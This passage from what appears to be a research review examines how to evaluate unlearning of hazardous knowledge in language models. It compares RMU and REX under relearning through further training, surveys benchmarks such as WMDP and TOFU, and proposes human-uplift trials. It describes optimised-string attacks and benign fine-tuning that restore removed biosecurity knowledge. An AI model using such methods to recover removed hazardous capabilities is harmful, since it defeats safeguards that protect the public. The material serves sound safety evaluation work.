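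Feng and colleagues also showed that results depend on how a tester reads the answer. The tester can check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, compare the probabilities of the answers' full texts, or let the model write freely. After an attack with an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% by what it wrote. Further training produced a similar split, most clearly in models treated with negative preference optimisation, whose scores recovered by letter but not by text. In a test of how short a prompt could draw out the right answer, the ranking of the two removal methods changed with the format.

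They propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. *Downstream task awareness* means a test should match how people will use the model. They recommend that testers state a limit on the information an attack may add, and report leakage separately for each answer format. They also suggest checking for memorisation. If a short prompt still makes the model recite a longer passage from the forget set, removal has failed, though a model that passes this check may still know the content.

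For hazardous knowledge, the second principle is more important. Few people who want to build a weapon already have four possible answers to choose from, as in a multiple-choice test. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* points to an exception, someone who has already narrowed a problem to a few candidates.

### Does the knowledge return after further training?

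There are two reasons to test a removal with further training, even though the first principle, taken strictly, would exclude it because training adds information by design. Many people who download a model train it further for ordinary purposes, so a removal that such training undoes gives little protection. Also, if the model recovers answers after training on texts that contain none of the targeted knowledge, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

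Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that further training restored an RMU model's cybersecurity score. They trained on the forget set itself, so by Feng and colleagues' argument the texts may have taught the answers again. Hu and colleagues' findings weaken that explanation, because if the documents answer only around a tenth of the questions, they cannot account for most of the recovery. Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier result on the biosecurity quiz, where training on a handful of examples from outside the forget set raised an RMU model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

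The most useful recent evidence comes from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine existing methods with its own, REX, on three current "mixture of experts" models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers gave every treated model the same ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, leaving out the life-science parts of the data.

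REX adds eight new experts to every layer. During training, hazardous texts can change only the new experts, and the model processes general texts without them, so hazardous knowledge gradually moves into the new experts. The developer then deletes them and applies RMU lightly to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains. REX resembles the removable modules built by Shilov and colleagues and by Roland and colleagues, except that it works on a model that has already been trained.

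| Biosecurity score (%) | Original model | After removal | After ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, RMU | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5, REX | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, RMU | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Intern-S2, REX | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, RMU | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4, REX | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

On Qwen3.5, further training on harmless data without life science undid about seven eighths of RMU's effect. That data seems unlikely to have taught the model so much biosecurity. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which had never learned the subject, gained nothing from further training on Wikipedia text. The quiz score before further training also poorly predicted the score afterwards, since RMU started below REX on Gemma 4 and ended almost 20 points above it.

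The comparison favours REX in one respect. Jin and colleagues trained the RMU models in their release form, but trained the REX models with the hazardous experts still attached and deleted those experts at the end. The last column therefore shows that REX survives the developer's training before release. A member of the public would start from the model without those experts, which further training might affect differently.

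Even with harmless texts, the score can rise without old knowledge returning. Feng and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known, so the questions must share patterns that help with guessing. To account for this, evaluators can give a reference model the same training and measure how much it gains. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU. The retrained model regained the forgotten answers most slowly, while models treated with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation regained them rapidly.

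A method that removes little knowledge can also appear robust, because the model has little to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving each model at many stages of unlearning and comparing versions that had nearly the same accuracy before the further training began.

Researchers disagree about which harmless texts restore removed knowledge. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, sorts these texts into tiers by how close their topic is to the forget set, and concludes that topic matters most. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure matters more. It reports that texts about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but texts about the same people in a different format did not. If this is right, testers need to decide which kinds of similarity make a text related, because choosing "unrelated" data by topic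 alone may miss the texts that restore the most knowledge.

### What the main benchmarks cover

Three other benchmarks often appear beside WMDP and TOFU. MUSE uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter books. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it tests whether a model can continue a removed passage word for word and answer questions about the content. Hu and colleagues say it also tests whether a passage can still be detected as training data. RWKU covers 200 famous people with about 13,100 test items, including fill-in-the-blank questions, reworded questions and nine kinds of attack, one of which switches language. RWKU provides no forget set or reference model. Besides its tests with further training, BLUR puts a question about removed content and a harmless question in the same prompt.

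The table compares these and other benchmarks on six tests. The entries for MUSE, RWKU and BLUR are based on descriptions in later papers. A dash means that the benchmark is not known to include that test in its usual set.

| Benchmark | Copy | Rewording | Translation | Deduction | Practical capability | Return after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | Answers only | – | Limited | – | – |
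| MUSE | Yes | Questions about the content | – | – | – | – |
| RWKU | Gaps to fill in | Yes | One kind of attack | – | – | – |
| BLUR | – | Mixed prompts | – | – | – | Yes |
| WMDP | – | One question per item | – | – | Quiz as stand-in | One extra experiment |
| WMDP++ | – | Attack prompts | – | – | Quiz as stand-in | – |
| Wu and colleagues' family facts | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Qian and colleagues | – | Aliases | – | Six forms | – | Other kinds of recovery |
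| Skow and colleagues' 174 languages | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

The "other kinds of recovery" include storing the weights less precisely. Unlearning often changes weights so slightly that rounding can cancel the change.

A developer could combine several of these benchmarks and cover five of the six columns quite well for personal facts or books. Hazardous-knowledge removal depends on the remaining column, practical capability, and the only test there would still be a quiz.

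### Testing what people can do

The direct way to measure practical capability is a trial in which researchers randomly assign people to work on a task with or without a model, and experts grade the results without knowing who had the model. Li and colleagues cite two early 2024 studies of AI and biological threats, by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. Each compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model.

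Li and colleagues objected that developers' own hazard tests were private and labour-intensive, and that each covered only a few routes to harm, so a model could do badly on them and still be dangerous in other ways. Outsiders also could not use the tests to improve removal methods. WMDP solved these problems by being public, automatic and broad, but it is less realistic than a trial. Researchers can use WMDP to develop removal methods and a trial to check the final model.

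The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* still uses WMDP as evidence about biological and chemical risk, and fairly describes it as measuring "dual-use conceptual knowledge". Jin and colleagues also measured hazard only with multiple-choice questions, so their results show that REX durably lowers scores on those questions, but not how much it reduces what a person could do with the model.

### A test that would fit the purpose

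A better test would compare four conditions: no model, the original model, the treated model, and a reference model. Researchers would assign participants at random and give everyone the same tasks. The share of the original help that survives is

remaining help = (*T* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*)

where *T*, *O* and *N* are the success rates with the treated model, with the original model and with no model. For the trained user in the five-piece example, removing only D leaves just under a quarter of the help. Putting the reference model's success rate in place of *T* gives the corresponding figure for a model that never saw the texts. If the treated model leaves much more help than that, the method has not removed what leaving the texts out would have kept from the model.

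Each task should require several facts, some common and some rare, and participants should have to find and combine them without a list of answers to choose from. Some participants should be beginners and others trained, and another group could have web search, because skill and search both affect how much a removal achieves.

Trials of this kind detect large effects more easily than small ones. If 1.5% of trained users succeed without a model and 14% succeed with the treated model, about 70 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the treated model raises success only to 1.9%, more than 10,000 people would be needed in each group. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by also recording which of the five pieces each participant obtained, because the model's effect on a single piece may be large even when hardly anyone finishes the task.

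Nobody could run such a trial openly with real weapons tasks, but a harmless technical field could stand in for the dangerous one, much as Li and colleagues supply material for practising removal on economics, law and physics. Training the reference model is feasible at a modest size, as O'Brien and colleagues showed by training filtered models from scratch. The results might not carry over to the largest models or to real hazards, so developers would still need private tests with vetted experts.

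Quicker tests can supplement the trial. Testers should ask the same questions in several languages, including some that the developer did not use for removal, and report both the worst result and the average. They should count only languages in which the original model could answer. They should also train the treated and reference models further on the same harmless texts, then ask about facts that those texts do not contain. Suppose both models start at 30%, and the treated model rises to 60% while the reference model reaches 34%. The texts or the format probably explain about 4 points of the treated model's rise, and the other 26 come from knowledge that the method left in place.

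The last thing to measure is how much harmless knowledge was lost. MMLU as a whole is too broad for this. In Jin and colleagues' biosecurity experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score. It would be more informative to ask the model questions from virologists, doctors and security staff about their own work, and have specialists grade its written answers. If the reference model cannot answer a harmless question either, the loss comes from the choice of texts, and the developer can avoid it only by removing less. Any further loss comes from the removal method, and a better method might prevent it.
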